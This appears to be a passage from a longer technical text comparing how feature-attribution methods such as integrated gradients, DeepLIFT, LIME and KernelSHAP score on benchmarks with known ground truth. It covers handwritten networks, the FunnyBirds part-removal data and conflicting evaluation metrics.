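If a network's weights are set by hand, we know what it uses. XAI-Units pairs each of seven generators of simple tabular data with a small handwritten network that performs one kind of operation, such as a weighted sum, an interaction or a logical rule. Most of the correct attribution scores are calculated by resetting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks on the same data. Every method except one version of LIME gave the correct scores for the handwritten weighted sum, up to rounding error, but the methods differed in accuracy on harder cases.

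In the conflict test, one feature can cancel another. Consider a unit with an input $x$ between 0 and 1 and a switch $c$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$y=\max(0,\ x-10c)$$

For $x=0.8$ and $c=1$, the response and both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also assigns zero to both inputs, because the unit stays off along the path from the baseline to the input. But turning off the switch $c$ would raise the response to 0.8. The Shapley value, which averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs can be added, assigns +0.4 to $x$ and −0.4 to $c$, showing that they have opposing effects.

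The average squared errors for the conflict and interaction tests were as follows:

| Method | Conflict, handwritten | Conflict, trained | Interaction, handwritten | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
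| LIME, linear | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

The methods ranked differently on the two small handwritten networks. Shapley sampling was best on the conflict network, while the three gradient-based methods were perfect on the interaction network. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, did worst on both, so its errors probably come more from the estimation than from the Shapley value itself.

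In another test, a feature with a value of zero matters to the output. Gradient times input always gives this feature no credit, because it multiplies the feature's gradient by zero. Its average squared error on the handwritten network was 11.9, while integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley sampling had no error.

The most practical result was the discovery of a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. One handwritten classifier has features that add the same constant to every class score and so cannot affect the class probabilities. DeepLIFT should give those features no importance, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the probabilities, whereas the original method applies it to the scores before they are converted to probabilities. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On the trained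 version of the same classifier, the faulty code had an error of only 0.002, so testing only trained networks would not have revealed the fault.

### Removing parts and measuring the change

An experimenter can find out what matters to a trained network's response by changing the image and recording how the response changes. However, removing something from a photograph usually leaves an unnatural hole. FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, avoids this by drawing each bird from separate parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, so removing a wing reveals the background behind it. The network is also trained on images of birds with missing parts, so such images are not new to it. A part's importance is the response to the complete bird minus the response to the bird without that part.

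Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this approach to black-and-white silhouettes, time series and tables. Some of the 50 bird classes look identical without colour, so they kept 47 and adapted a pretrained ResNet50 to classify them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89. The correct importance comes from the network's own responses, so its mistakes do not invalidate the test.

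They compared each map with the correct one using three measures. Similarity is the sum, over all pixels, of the smaller of the two maps' values. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a map ranks important pixels above randomly chosen ones, and a random map scores 0.5. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the information lost by using the map in place of the correct one, so lower is better.

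| Method | Similarity | AUC | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |

LIME is the worst method by similarity but the best by both other measures. Scores also varied widely around the averages. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.43, close to the largest possible for that average. Its maps must therefore have matched the correct ones closely for some birds and hardly at all for others.

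LIME and KernelSHAP have an advantage in AUC because they first divide the picture into superpixels, which easily separates a white bird from a black background. Their maps can then rank the bird above the background without identifying which part of the bird matters. A map that marks the whole bird uniformly would be a good control. If it also scored about 0.9, the AUC would measure little except whether a method can find the silhouette.

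Removing one part at a time has the same limitation as occlusion maps. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify the species, the supposed ground truth assigns both parts zero importance. The method also gives every pixel in a part the same importance. If the network uses only the tip of a wing, a map that marks just the tip will score badly because it is more precise than the ground truth.

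### Why the rankings conflict

The reversal for LIME comes partly from the scores themselves. Suppose an image has ten pixels and the correct map gives 0.5 to each of pixels 1 and 2. Map A gives 0.5 to pixel 1 and 0.5 to an irrelevant pixel. Map B gives 0.2 to each correct pixel and spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the other eight. A has the higher similarity, 0.5 to 0.4, because its importance is more concentrated. B has the higher AUC, 1 to 0.69, and a much better KL divergence, because it gives some importance to both correct pixels while A gives none to pixel 2.

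Tied values also cause a problem in the pointing game, where a map wins if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that Quantus, a popular evaluation library, counts a win if any of the pixels tied for highest lies on the object. A LIME map may have hundreds or thousands of tied pixels in its best superpixel, and only one of them has to lie on the object. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP. The leading methods' scores also moved closer together when all maps were averaged over the same 16 by 16 pixel squares.

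The way a benchmark defines the correct answer can determine how methods rank before they are tested. For their tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues divide each feature's range into 100 steps and define its importance as the change in the model's output when the feature drops by one step. This is almost the definition of a gradient, and the gradient scored 0.980 for similarity, compared with 0.642 for integrated gradients and 0.560 for LIME. On the silhouettes, where the intervention removes a whole part, the gradient had no such lead.

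Two interventions on the same pixel can have very different effects. In the saturated one-pixel network from the beginning, at $x=2$, the gradient correctly gives the effect of a small change, and integrated gradients correctly gives the effect of turning the pixel black. A benchmark that uses only one of these changes can't establish which method is better in general.

The ranking of methods also depends on the network. When Domeniconi and colleagues used ARCC to score maps of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DeepLIFT had the highest average of the ten unrefined methods on VGG11, at 0.54, and the lowest on Swin-Tiny, at 0.07. The correct maps for these photographs are not known, so some of the difference may come from how ARCC scores maps of transformers. Even so, the result is a reason to test a method on the type of network it will be used to explain.

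### How closely a toy resembles a trained network

Handwritten networks answer the objection about planted features, but they may have problems that are rare in trained networks, or lack problems that are common in them. Lee and colleagues say that performance on their handwritten networks may not carry over to real ones. In their conflict test, for example, integrated gradients had about three times as much error on the handwritten network as on the trained one. They suspect that training spreads a cancellation over many neurons, so that some still pass a gradient when others are off.

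The comparison is imperfect because the trained networks don't compute the intended function exactly. Their mean squared prediction error on the conflict data was 0.16, but the correct scores still came from the intended function, so a map could be penalized for accurately showing a trained network's mistake. On the interaction data, the error for integrated gradients rose from zero to 0.084, and we can't tell how much of that increase came from the method and how much from the network.

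In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied curve detectors, units in the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular orientations. They worked out from the trained weights how earlier layers build these units, then set the weights of an artificial version by hand. Like the networks in XAI-Units, the artificial version has known weights, but its design comes from a trained network. If a saliency method misses the pixels that suppress these hand-built units, the error is more likely to matter in practice than one on a three-pixel unit.

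Success on the copy would be weaker evidence about the original, whose units may respond to things that the copy leaves out. An experimenter can look for such differences by showing both versions the same photographs, then changing individual pixels slightly and checking that both versions react in the same way. The second step is needed because two units can agree on every training image and still have different gradients.
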